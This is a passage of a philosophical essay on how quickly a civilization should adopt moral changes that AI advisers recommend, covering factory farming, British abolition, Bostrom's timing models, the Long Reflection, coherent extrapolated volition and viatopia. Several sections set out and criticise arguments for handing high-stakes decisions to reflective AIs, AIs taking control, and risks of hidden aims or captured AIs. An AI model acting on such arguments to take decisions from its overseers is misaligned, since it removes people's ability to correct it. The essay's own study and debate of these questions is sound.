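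Industrial farming may be such a wrong. According to Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare*, people slaughter more than 80 billion farmed land animals a year, and estimates for farmed fish range from 29 billion to 149 billion. *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019) puts the number of farmed land animals alive at any time at about 31 billion, with 74 per cent of them in factory farms, but warns that the percentage relies heavily on a source whose methods are unclear. If the percentage is roughly right, each year of delay adds about 23 billion animal-years of life in factory farms.

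The harm from waiting may also grow. The research organization Rethink Priorities projects that farms could slaughter 11 billion more chickens, 19 billion more fish and some 4 trillion more insects in 2033 than in 2023. Whether insects can suffer is uncertain. But a civilization that plans to spend forty years on a change because the present harm seems bearable should check how large the harm will be in year twenty.

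Since nobody can end a wrong before recognizing it, Williams recommends preparing for wrongs in general. This means treating intellectual progress, especially in ethics, as urgent enough to justify sacrifices on the scale of a war, and building a society that can change quickly once it finds a mistake. For example, a country could save money for moral emergencies and avoid building towns that people can cross only by car, in case it ever has to give up cars.

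In the toy model of how long a change should take, following this advice means reducing *a*, which measures how badly a civilization handles disruption. With *a* at 100, the best duration was 10 years. If preparation cut *a* to 25, the best duration would be 5 years. A civilization can start preparing before its advisers have finished thinking, because it doesn't need to know which change is coming.

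The argument supports fast inquiry more than fast adoption. Williams points out that until people know what they are doing wrong, any social changes will be random and as likely to do harm as good. The argument also applies to whatever values the advisers recommend. Williams holds that even a society arranged exactly as the reader thinks best would probably be committing a catastrophe. A civilization that changed its values in a year would therefore need to be able to change them again.

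### Gradual and immediate abolition

The end of slavery in the British colonies shows that a slow change can harm people other than those who choose it. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but left slavery in place. In 1823 leading abolitionists founded a society for the "mitigation and gradual abolition" of slavery, and Parliament asked the colonies to treat enslaved people better. Most colonial assemblies, which planters controlled, did very little.

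Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker from Leicester, replied in 1824 with a pamphlet called *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*. She argued that the promise of eventual freedom had weakened the movement by letting sympathetic people feel they had done their duty, while the planters used the time to organize. She called gradual abolition "the very master-piece of satanic policy". She also urged households to stop buying sugar grown by slaves, which they could do without waiting for Parliament. Women's anti-slavery societies took up her cause, and in 1830 the national society dropped the word "gradual" from its name.

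Parliament's abolition act came into force in 1834. It turned most of the roughly 800,000 enslaved people into "apprentices", who had to go on working for their former owners without pay for most of the week. The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the freed people nothing. Apprenticeship was supposed to last up to six years, but protests ended it in 1838. Between Heyrick's pamphlet and 1838, people in the colonies lived through a combined total of about eleven million years of slavery or forced apprenticeship.

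Parliament would not have passed immediate abolition in 1824, so we can't use those years to measure what a bolder vote would have saved. We can test the case for apprenticeship more directly. Its supporters argued that planters and workers needed time to get used to wages. Antigua, like Bermuda, skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone on the first day, and the disorder that Antigua's planters had predicted did not follow. This is evidence against needing the delay, though larger colonies might have had more trouble, because Antigua had little spare land and most freed people had to keep working on the plantations.

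Williams accepts that slave owners in the American South were right that abolition would damage their economy and disrupt their way of life. But they were wrong to think that these losses could outweigh the wrong of slavery. The extra weight Cohen gives to what already exists would not have supported their case either, since it does not protect injustice.

The toy model adds the harm from waiting to the harm from disruption as if the same people suffered both. In the colonies, waiting hurt the enslaved and disruption hurt the planters. Suppose the people who set the pace notice only a tenth of the harm from waiting. If the true *w* is 2, they will act as if it were 0.2 and choose a duration of about 32 years instead of 10, believing they have found a sensible balance. The total harm will be about 35 instead of 20, and the victims will suffer nearly all of it.

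Martin Luther King Jr. made a similar complaint in 1963, in a letter from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama. Eight white clergymen had called the protests against segregation there "unwise and untimely". King replied that for Black Americans "Wait" had "almost always meant 'Never'", and criticized the moderate who "paternalistically believes he can set the timetable for another man's freedom". He also rejected the idea that time cures injustice by itself, writing that time is neutral and people can use it well or badly. The civilization that waits ten years without studying its advisers' argument uses those years badly.

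King was writing about people who could say for themselves that they were being wronged and wanted it to stop. Hens and voles can't, so someone has to judge on their behalf, and may judge wrongly. The letter therefore doesn't prove that every change somebody calls urgent is urgent, but it gives citizens who would spend a forty-year wait comfortably a reason to distrust their preference for it. They could ask what they would choose if they might have to spend those years as one of the animals.

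### Stopping a wrong without new values

One reply is that a society can often stop a wrong by acting on values it already has, and then take its time revising its deeper values. Heyrick's readers were mostly Christians who already believed that stealing was a sin. King appealed to the Constitution and the Declaration of Independence. According to Our World in Data, surveys worldwide show that most people find common farming practices unacceptable, even where people eat a lot of meat. A government could ban the worst of those practices without changing what anyone values for its own sake.

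Acting on existing values would also make a slow revision easier to defend. If a civilization can prevent 60 per cent of the yearly harm this way, *w* in the toy model falls from 2 to 0.8, and the best duration for the rest of the change rises from 10 years to about 16. People who want more time to think therefore have a special reason to deal promptly with the wrongs they already recognize.

How many cases this reply covers depends partly on why people tolerate practices they say are unacceptable. Some shoppers don't know how farmers raised the chicken they are buying. Others would gladly pay more if everyone had to. A law would help in both cases. But some people know the facts and care more about cheap meat than about hens. Unless a majority outvotes them, the practice will change only if they come to care more about hens, which is a value revision. A survey that asks only whether a practice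 is acceptable can't distinguish these groups.

A civilization's existing values can also conflict. The wilderness civilization already believes that an animal's pain matters, so it could stop poisoning the voles in its barns tomorrow. But most of the voles live in the reserves, and it also believes that nobody should interfere there. People have to decide which of the two values should take priority for those voles.

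Bentham's Bulldog adds that people tend to make the moral changes they least oppose first, so the errors left for AI advisers to point out will tend to be the ones people least want to correct. If this is right, the reply works best for wrongs a society is already embarrassed about and worst for the most surprising recommendations. It doesn't help at all with wrongs nobody has recognized yet, which are the ones that worry Williams most.

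Some of the victims will have to wait for people to change. Their suffering is a reason to change faster, but it has to be weighed against the time people need to learn the new values and find mistakes in them.

### What delay costs the distant future

Some philosophers think the largest loss from delay is the people who would otherwise have existed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delaying humanity's spread into space. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Each star could perhaps power computers that perform 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. At those rates the stars could support 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If only biological humans count, with ten billion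 around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of disaster matters more than hurrying, even though the losses from delay seem an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, whereas a disaster that prevents humanity from ever reaching the stars loses all of it. Suppose that the future lasts a billion years and is equally valuable throughout. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of its value, the same as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing everything. Bostrom therefore estimated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

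These disasters include extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit what humanity can become, such as spreading bad values through the galaxy with no way to correct them. On the same assumptions, a thousand years of reflection would lose a millionth of the future, so reflecting for that long would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good outcome by more than one in a million.

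Toby Ord's time estimates fit this reasoning. He has said that the Long Reflection should ideally last thousands of years. In a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that he had calculated an upper bound of millions of years before humanity starts to lose "appreciable fractions of the future".

But these figures cover only what humanity loses by arriving late. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* objects that everybody might die during the reflection. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization is one in a thousand each century. Over a thousand years the chance is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the loss from arriving late. Ord's answer is to make humanity safe before the reflection begins. If humanity can't get the risk very low, the danger of a catastrophe will limit how long the reflection can last well before the loss of stars does.

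The calculation also assumes that it is bad if possible people never exist. On a *person-affecting* view, outcomes matter only for people who exist now or will exist anyway, so it wrongs nobody if a galaxy's worth of possible people never exist. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view should care more about speed, because people alive today can benefit from new technology only if it arrives before they die.

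### What delay costs people alive now

More than twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worked out what the person-affecting view implies for AI. About 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them, but it might also kill everyone. Bostrom compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In the simplest version of the model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence arrives safely, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, then launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

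(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should accept such a risk. The calculation treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40, and it ignores the option of waiting until AI is safer.

The next version includes the option to wait. In it, about one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, while safety research reduces the remaining risk by some percentage. The table shows how long *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends waiting.

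| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now: 5% | Risk now: 20% | Risk now: 50% | Risk now: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the second row, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as that reduction saves more people than will die in the meantime. The gains and losses balance when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes eight months from a risk of 20 per cent and more than nine years from 50 per cent. The waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon falls. They are also short when research is very slow and the risk is not extreme, because waiting achieves little.

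More elaborate versions of the model give each extra year of life less value than the one before, or have safety research speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In many of these versions, the best policy is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. The old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

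Bostrom leaves future generations out of his model and says that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The model is also about when to launch a technology, not how fast to change values. It is relevant here because Ord wrote under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he had pictured the Long Reflection taking place before superintelligence, with the help of narrower and safer tools. If people needed superintelligence to cure ageing, a thousand-year reflection would deprive everyone now alive, and some forty generations after them, of the chance of a much longer life.

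Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years without superintelligence. Waiting fifty years would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. How much present people lose while a civilization reflects therefore depends largely on what it postpones. They would lose a great deal if it postponed medicine, but little if it postponed settling distant galaxies.

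### Why the time limits differ so much

Ord and Bostrom both weigh delay against risk, but Ord's limit on delay is millions of years, while the limit in Bostrom's recent model is usually less than ten. The limits differ because a year of delay uses up a different share of what is at stake in each case. The table shows how long a wait would be worthwhile to make success one percentage point likelier, assuming that the change is already very likely to succeed. For the person and the hen, success means rescue from whatever is harming them.

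| What is at stake | How long it lasts | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future in space | A billion years | 10 million years |
| One person's remaining life | 40 years | About 5 months |
| The life of a chicken raised for meat | About 6 weeks | About 10 hours |

If we simply add up all the value at stake, the first row far outweighs the others. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be priorities "one, two, three and four". By this reasoning alone, enslaved people should wait ten million years for freedom if the delay made humanity's future one percentage point safer. Many people would reject any theory that implied this.

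In practice, a civilization rarely has to choose between acting quickly and waiting. It can free slaves or close a factory farm now and still leave the galaxies alone for a thousand years, because doing the former doesn't determine what happens to the galaxies. The short time limit applies to ending the harm that people are doing today, and the long one applies to irreversible steps that would shape the whole future.

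The reasons to act quickly and the reasons to wait conflict only when the same act could both relieve suffering and cause permanent harm. Releasing a self-spreading genetic change might end the voles' suffering in the reserves within a few years, but it might also be impossible to reverse. The voles' short lives are a reason to act immediately, and the chance of a permanent mistake is a reason to wait. A slower method, such as vaccinating one valley at a time, would leave more voles to suffer but would let people correct a mistake. How much extra suffering is worth accepting to keep that option depends on how likely a mistake is and how quickly a trial would reveal it.

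### When nobody can hold still

Competition may prevent a civilization from choosing how fast its values change. Suppose that two societies start out the same size. One puts all its spare wealth into growth and grows by 3 per cent a year. The other spends some of its spare wealth on sick animals and grows by 2 per cent. The second society makes up about 40 per cent of the total after forty years, but less than 1 per cent after five hundred. By then hardly anyone lives in a society that cares for animals, even though nobody was argued out of caring for them.

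While one country takes decades to think, a rival could also use powerful AI to take control and fix its own values permanently. In an earlier example, the chance of a hidden mistake halved every five years, and the best wait before an irreversible change was about fifteen years. If there is also a 3 per cent chance each year that a rival will act first and leave the civilization with nothing, the best wait falls to between seven and eight years.

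This threat is a weaker reason to change values quickly than it seems. Teaching everyone to care about wild animals within a year would not stop a hostile neighbour. Better defences, treaties and inspections might, and people can work on those without changing their values. If every country instead rushed to fix its values before the others did, each would create the threat that the others feared.

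Enforcing a delay is dangerous too. Bostrom says a pause in AI development could backfire, because the work might move to less scrupulous countries or secret military programmes, or the pause might become a permanent ban. An authority strong enough to prevent all this could push the world towards totalitarianism. A civilization that relied on such an authority to protect its period of reflection could end up with that authority's values locked in.

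### Lock-in or drift

Bentham's Bulldog argues that over a very long time, values will either stay roughly as they are or change a great deal. They will stay the same only if somebody locks them in, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced every later society to share their values. Otherwise, values will drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently, and will probably end up alien to us and no closer to the moral truth. So people who reject the advice of reflective AIs because it might lead to alien values overlook that the alternatives lead to alien values too.

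The essay describes four possible futures:

- Humans make the main decisions for ever, perhaps with advice from AI.
- AI takes control and locks in something close to our present values.
- AI takes control, but nobody steers its values in any direction.
- AIs that reflect carefully on ethics take control and let their values follow the arguments.

Bentham's Bulldog favours the last option, on certain conditions, and expects human control to fail eventually because AI will be so much more capable. Critics could answer that we might lock in only our most important values and let the others change. Bentham's Bulldog replies that on the highest-stakes questions, people would still have to choose between fixing their values and letting them drift.

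The dilemma has much less force over forty years than over very long periods. If a society loses 0.1 per cent of its deep principles each year through drift, it still has 96 per cent of them after forty years, but only 37 per cent after a thousand. A civilization can therefore spread a change over a generation without much danger that its values will drift in the meantime. If a reflection lasts thousands of years, however, the people who finish it may share little with those who began it, and they may have changed for reasons unrelated to reflection.

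Values either stay roughly the same or change, but not every change deserves to be called drift. It is drift when people give up a value because societies that held it grew more slowly, but giving it up because of a good argument they couldn't answer is closer to learning. The fourth future depends on this distinction, since its AIs are supposed to change their values without drifting. If AIs can do this, the essay needs a separate argument that humans can't, or that humans who use AI advice can't.

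Bentham's Bulldog argues that people spend little time on moral philosophy, often ignore its conclusions even when they accept them, and may be too slow for the decisions ahead. These are serious reasons to doubt how well humans would do, but they don't show that people have only two options.

Another option is to protect the conditions under which people correct their mistakes and leave the values open, much as *The Long (Self-)Correction* recommends. Williams illustrates the difference with laws. In 1861 the US Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which, if the states had ratified it, would have permanently denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. By contrast, a sunset clause makes a law expire after some years unless people who have lived under it vote to keep it.

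This option still commits people to some values. A rule that nobody may silence critics or make an irreversible choice for everyone expresses values such as tolerance and humility, which a later generation might reject. But if those values turned out to be mistaken, people would still be free to say so and change the rule. If the Corwin Amendment had become law, by contrast, Congress would have had no lawful way to end slavery, even if Americans had changed their minds about it.

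Protecting the conditions for correction doesn't remove the pressure of competition either. Even if its citizens can argue freely, the society that cares for its sick animals still grows more slowly than its neighbour. It needs an agreement that keeps the faster-growing society from using its wealth to decide how everyone else lives. Its best chance of getting one is early, while it still makes up 40 per cent of the total.

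## Ways to think fast and change slowly

People who wanted to keep a civilization's values open to correction would have to agree on what to slow (inquiry, the adoption of new values, or irreversible commitments), who decides, and what would end the delay. The best-known proposals differ widely on these questions.

### The Long Reflection and its critics

In *The Precipice* (2020), the book that set out the Long Reflection, Toby Ord describes three stages. Humanity first makes itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then works out what it wants, and only then pursues it. *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson 2021) quotes Ord's central requirement that people be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aims before each bold step they may not be able to reverse. Ord's examples of such steps include genetically improving human biology.

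Ord's 2026 comments under *The Long (Self-)Correction* make the proposal more modest than its name suggests. Humanity would reflect before superintelligence, without a formal structure, using tools such as Wikipedia and theorem provers. It would hold back only radical technologies, each until people were sure that the risk was low, found that they couldn't avoid the risk, or worked out a safer version.

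On this reading, the Long Reflection slows irreversible commitments but not the adoption of new values. The wilderness civilization could stop treasuring its forests within a year, as long as it held back the self-spreading genetic change. Keeping people from adopting new values before they understand them would require a different remedy.

Robin Hanson, the economist who warned about cultural drift, objects that irreversible change is common and usually comes from many small choices that push in the same direction. Within a few decades, they add up to something a society could undo only with enormous difficulty. Hanson thinks preventing such change for centuries would take a world government, and that people would get used to a static world of discussion and might come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

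Ord calls this an attack on a straw man. His version wouldn't stop all change, but small choices could still add up. People in the wilderness case might build clinics in the valleys, breed hares that depend on vets, and stop teaching children the old farewell to the dead. After fifty years they could hardly restore the former way of life, even though nobody had taken a step that the Long Reflection would delay.

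Even Ord's version would be hard to enforce. Ord would prefer the bare minimum of binding international rules to a single world state, but even those rules would have to stop every country from building superintelligence for as long as the reflection lasted, ideally thousands of years. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (Stocker 2020), Felix Stocker doubts that humanity could make itself safe without first making momentous decisions. *Long reflection*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that safety may depend on irreversible choices about global governance or space, which are the choices people were supposed to reflect on. Stocker also asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

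### Compressing the reflection into a few years

*For A Deep Reflection* proposes that AI could do the thinking in a few years, so nobody would have to enforce a pause for millennia. Some people doubt that extra reflection improves big decisions, and the essay responds with a form of the reversal test, which is to ask them whether they would want people to reflect less. Doubters can pass the test by explaining why more thinking stops helping at some point.

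One commenter on the essay offers such an explanation. Every step of reasoning may contain an error, so a long chain that nobody checks against the world will probably go wrong somewhere. If an argument has fifty steps and each is 98 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that all fifty are sound is about 36 per cent. If people could test the result after every ten steps, each set of ten would have about an 82 per cent chance of being sound, and after a failure they would have to redo only those ten. The commenter therefore wants people to reflect and expand into space at the same time. That seems risky because expansion may be hard to reverse, but the same approach suits the wilderness civilization, which can tend a valley while its advisers are still thinking.

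Compressing the reflection also requires building superintelligence first. Ord would reflect before building it, because he thinks humanity doesn't have to run that risk. And if people needed twenty years to learn the new values, they would have to arrange most of that delay separately from the reflection.

### Acting only on what people could come to understand

An older proposal would let an AI act on people's behalf, but require it to be more cautious when its reasons were harder to explain. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what Fred would want if he knew better. Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want in common if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished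 we were", and had grown up further together. An AI would predict this and act on it.

Yudkowsky measures how far such a prediction goes beyond present people by how hard it would be to explain to them, and calls this *distance*:

- At a short distance, people would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion.
- At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious.
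- At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

The AI should need much stronger grounds to do something than to prevent something, and the difference should grow the further it looks into humanity's future. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's remote future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but is probably a reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have.

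The belief that a vole's pain matters is probably a short distance from the wilderness civilization's current values, since its people already accept that a dog's pain matters. A plan to redesign predators might be a medium distance away. If people's remote descendants would treasure owls for reasons nobody can yet grasp, the AI should block the genetic change that would wipe out owls, even though it couldn't explain why.

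This rule ties the pace of change to people's learning instead of a timetable. As people learn and get closer to a conclusion, the AI may do more. But how close they are depends on who explains it to them. A persuasive enough AI could make almost any conclusion easy to reach, so the rule needs a way to exclude manipulation.

Yudkowsky withdrew the rules about influence from the core of the proposal two days after writing them, but left both the rules and the retraction in the paper. If every change needs broad agreement, then changing that requirement does too, and people might never escape a mistake the programmers made at the start. Yudkowsky also considered a *Last Judge*, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But an American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might have rejected it. Yudkowsky thinks interracial marriage would have disgusted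 even most abolitionists.

*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* raises the more basic objection that nobody has a theory of what in a person can become wise. Without such a theory, programmers can't tell whether an AI has predicted a wiser Fred or invented somebody else.

### A good place to wait

William MacAskill now treats the Long Reflection as one example of a broader idea. *Viatopia* (2026), from the research group Forethought, defines *viatopia* as an intermediate state of society that is on track to reach a future close to the best possible. A society can aim for viatopia without knowing what that future looks like, just as lost hikers can sensibly climb to higher ground without knowing where they should end up.

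MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim at it, but each generation's ideal has looked terrible to later ones. Others solve the most urgent problem, then the next, an approach Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once, because people would have no way to rank them.

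The philosopher John Rawls described *primary goods*, such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. MacAskill looks for similar goods for whole societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia should also keep many futures possible and help better arguments win over time. In the wilderness case, this might mean training vets, keeping breeding stocks of every species and leaving some valleys wild while people debate what to do.

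These measures mainly slow irreversible commitments. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, for example, suggests delaying large-scale settlement and mining in space, since whoever gets those resources could shape the future for a very long time. Viatopia doesn't specify who should make such decisions or when to leave the waystation. MacAskill also wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. If those institutions are flawed, their stability will make it harder to keep other futures possible.

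### Handing decisions to reflective AI

In all these arrangements except Yudkowsky's, people can ignore excellent advice. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to do so often, and therefore wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions itself. Developers can build AI with moral aims in mind, whereas evolution shaped humans without any, so AI could become far more virtuous than people, as well as more intelligent and much faster.

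Bentham's Bulldog also thinks the stakes are very high. A future that follows a compromise between reasonable moral theories might have less than a tenth of the value of one that follows the right theory. A future that nobody steers might have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. These are guesses, but if they are roughly right, leaving humans in charge could lose 99 per cent of the possible value.

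The proposal does not apply to AI as it is. People should hand over most decisions only when AIs meet six conditions:

- There is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from studying their inner workings.
- They are good at philosophy, care about finding moral truths, and sometimes reach views that people don't hold.
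- They remain willing to revise their values and don't want to lock them in.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, which for most high-stakes decisions means far more intelligent than people.
- They have already made good low-stakes decisions, and have spent a period advising humans on high-stakes ones.

The condition about philosophy is the hardest to check. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests having human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, then having the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can usually recognize philosophy that is better than what they could write themselves. It would fail if the graders in some generation lost this ability, or if equally skilled reasoners kept reaching different conclusions.

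The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed another plan, in which developers would build several AIs with different habits of reasoning, such as how much they trust intuition, and see which does best on questions with checkable answers. They would then ask the winner the moral questions. The plan depends on the same habits working in both areas, but an AI could be excellent at forecasting and physics and still start from the wrong moral intuitions.

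Some critics object that handing over decisions would take political power from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that most future minds may be digital, and that humans left in charge could ignore their interests entirely. One way to hand over decisions is to give digital minds political rights, since they would win ordinary votes if they came to outnumber humans. Bostrom estimates that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and Bentham's Bulldog uses this estimate to argue that billions of beings could benefit for each human who lost influence. Bentham's Bulldog also suggests that votes may matter only because they lead to better decisions. People already let representatives decide for them, deny children the vote, and don't ask voters which cancer treatments to develop.

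These replies are hard to reconcile. If votes matter only for their results, then digital minds without a vote lose nothing as long as somebody looks after them, and giving them the vote is not an improvement in itself. A commenter at Forethought makes a more useful distinction between running one's own life and having power over society's biggest questions. Most people already have almost none of that power, and under a good AI ruler they might have more control over their own lives than they do today. But some decisions involve both, as when a family says a private farewell to its dead by scattering the ashes in a forest that belongs to everyone.

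Another objection is that humans could stay in charge and consult AI. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving an amateur a veto over the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while a citizen who vetoes tending the forests may be disputing the goal rather than how to reach it. The comparison holds only if the AIs are also better than humans at choosing goals, which the test of their philosophical ability would have to show.

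The readers worry most that a company or state will take control of the AIs, since it can rewrite an AI's mind in ways that nobody can rewrite a human's. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that governments require the leading AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan, while outside investigators check for collusion. AIs that served a powerful owner wouldn't be virtuous, so people shouldn't hand over decisions to them anyway. The readers reply that an owner could build virtuous AIs, wait until they were in charge, and then change them. Tests before the handover can't rule this out, so somebody would have to guard the AIs for as long as they governed.

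If the handover comes early, Bentham's Bulldog would like a legal way for humans to take control back, much as a constitutional convention can replace a government. A Forethought podcast episode on the proposal discusses whether people should keep this power or "tie ourselves to the mast". Such a law would work only if the AIs obeyed it, so it would protect people from AIs wise enough to step down but not from AIs with hidden aims.

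### Dividing the near from the far

As a compromise, Bentham's Bulldog suggests letting present human values govern the solar system while reflective AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care a great deal about what happens near Earth and very little about distant galaxies, but nearly all the resources are far away.

An invented example shows why both sides might accept. Suppose that by the citizens' values, 95 per cent of what they could gain lies near Earth, while by the AI's values 99 per cent lies further away.

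| Who controls what | Value to citizens | Value by the AI's standards |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens control everything | 100 | 0 |
| Each side gets half of each region | 50 | 50 |
| Citizens get the near region, AI the far one | 95 | 99 |

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes a related bargain, in which people trade influence depending on which moral view turns out to be right, with AI as the trusted arbiter. But these deals assume that each side is at worst indifferent to what the other does. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best use of distant space might horrify most people, for example if it meant creating vast numbers of barely happy lives. If citizens counted that as a loss of 150, the division would leave them at −55.

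The compromise also does nothing for anyone near Earth who suffers under present values. Bentham's Bulldog considers good values elsewhere worth this drawback. In the wilderness case, every vole lives near Earth, so the AI might fill a distant galaxy with kinder ecosystems while the voles in the reserves kept starving.

The two sides would not stay equally strong either. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first exploits space could gain perhaps a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and could dominate everyone else without fighting. People near Earth would then keep their independence only as long as the AI honoured the deal. The deal would also have to let them change their values, or it would lock in their mistakes.

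### Trials, expiry dates and repeated votes

A civilization could adopt some more modest methods without superintelligence or a world treaty. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* recommends starting with changes that nearly everyone accepts, then taking small steps, seeing what happens, and thinking again. There may be few changes to start with, since the commenter doubts that even replacing factory-farmed meat with equally tasty plant-based food has enough support.

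Communities that want to try a new value could go first. If more volunteered than the civilization needed, it could choose among them by lottery and compare those it chose with those it didn't. This would show how the change affected willing communities, but not how it would affect unwilling ones.

If a policy has an expiry date, its supporters must gather a majority to continue it, whereas otherwise its opponents would have to gather one to end it. The trial has to be long enough for people to learn something from it. If each year has a one in ten chance of a hard winter, a five-year trial has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and a fifteen-year trial has a 79 per cent chance. Renewal can still become a habit, especially once thousands of people work in the clinics. Letting a law expire also cannot remove a genetic change from the wild.

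Voting more than once protects people against sudden swings of opinion. If a week-long campaign of conversations with AI moved opinion by 20 points, and that shift halved every three and a half months, less than a fifth of a point would remain after two years. A second vote then would show that most of the shift was temporary, unless someone repeated the campaign just before it.

Votes a generation apart have a different purpose. They let people see how the first children raised with the new values turned out before the next vote. The table assumes that the votes are independent and that each has a 20 per cent chance of approving a bad change and an 80 per cent chance of approving a good one.

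| Approvals required | Chance that a bad change passes | Chance that a good change passes |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 80% |
| Two | 4% | 64% |
| Three | 0.8% | 51% |

Requiring a change to pass three votes stops nearly every bad change, but it also stops almost half of the good ones. In practice the votes would not be independent, because people who grew up with the new values would tend to approve of them. The civilization could reduce this problem by also requiring a majority in the regions that had not yet changed.

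None of the arrangements slows inquiry, but otherwise they have little in common.

| Arrangement | What it slows | Who decides | What ends the waiting | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Reflection | Irreversible commitments | No single body | A judgement about each technology | Small changes add up, or enforcement fails |
| AI-compressed reflection | Irreversible commitments, for a few years | Left open | The end of the inquiry | Nobody tests long chains of argument |
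| Coherent extrapolated volition | Acts that people couldn't yet understand | An AI that predicts people's wishes | People's growing understanding | The AI persuades instead of explaining |
| Viatopia | Irreversible commitments | Left open | Left open | Stable institutions preserve mistakes |
| Handing decisions to AI | Nothing once the AIs are in charge | Reflective AIs | Success on six conditions | Tests miss an error, or someone captures the AIs |
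| Trials, expiry dates and repeated votes | Adoption and irreversible commitments | Voters | Repeated approval | Good changes fail, and victims wait |

### The wilderness case under two arrangements

Suppose first that the wilderness civilization hands its decisions to AI by putting its advisers, who meet all six conditions, in charge of the land agency. They believe their argument, so they begin treating animals in all hundred valleys and finish within five years. Few citizens have changed their values by then. A woman who goes to scatter her mother's ashes finds feeding stations and a vaccination team. She has read the argument and can't fault it, but she feels that someone has taken the forest from her.

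The advisers might choose to act more slowly. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if it matters for people to make their own decisions, AIs that were better at moral reasoning would know this. They might decide to wait until more citizens understood the change. The pace of change would then depend on the AIs' choice, and the civilization would have no way to make them wait if they chose not to.

Now suppose the civilization keeps its decisions and uses the modest devices. It publishes the argument at once and stops poisoning the voles in its barns, which almost nobody opposes. Twelve valleys volunteer for a trial, and the government picks three by lottery. The law expires after fifteen years, bans any genetic change that can spread by itself, and lists in advance what would count as failure. If the trial goes well and voters approve, thirty more valleys join. After forty years, a final vote extends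 the care to the remaining valleys, though people can still choose to leave some wild.

If the advisers are right, the slow route is much worse for the animals. The fast route leaves 250 valley-years without care (an average of fifty valleys for five years). The slow route leaves 3,130, even if the last vote covers every valley, because 97 valleys go without care for fifteen years and 67 of those for another twenty-five.

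But perhaps the care keeps more voles alive in autumn only for them to starve in winter, and the advisers have missed this. Suppose each valley-year of care then does as much harm as it would otherwise have done good, and people discover the mistake after fifteen years on either route. By then, the fast route would have caused 1,250 valley-years of harm and the slow one 45.

If the civilization can stop the care as soon as it discovers the mistake, the slow route does better only if the chance of such a mistake is above about 70 per cent. Few people would think it that high after the best philosophers had looked for a flaw and found none. If the fast route instead uses a genetic change that nobody can undo, and the harm lasts a thousand years, the slow route does better whenever the chance is above about 3 per cent.

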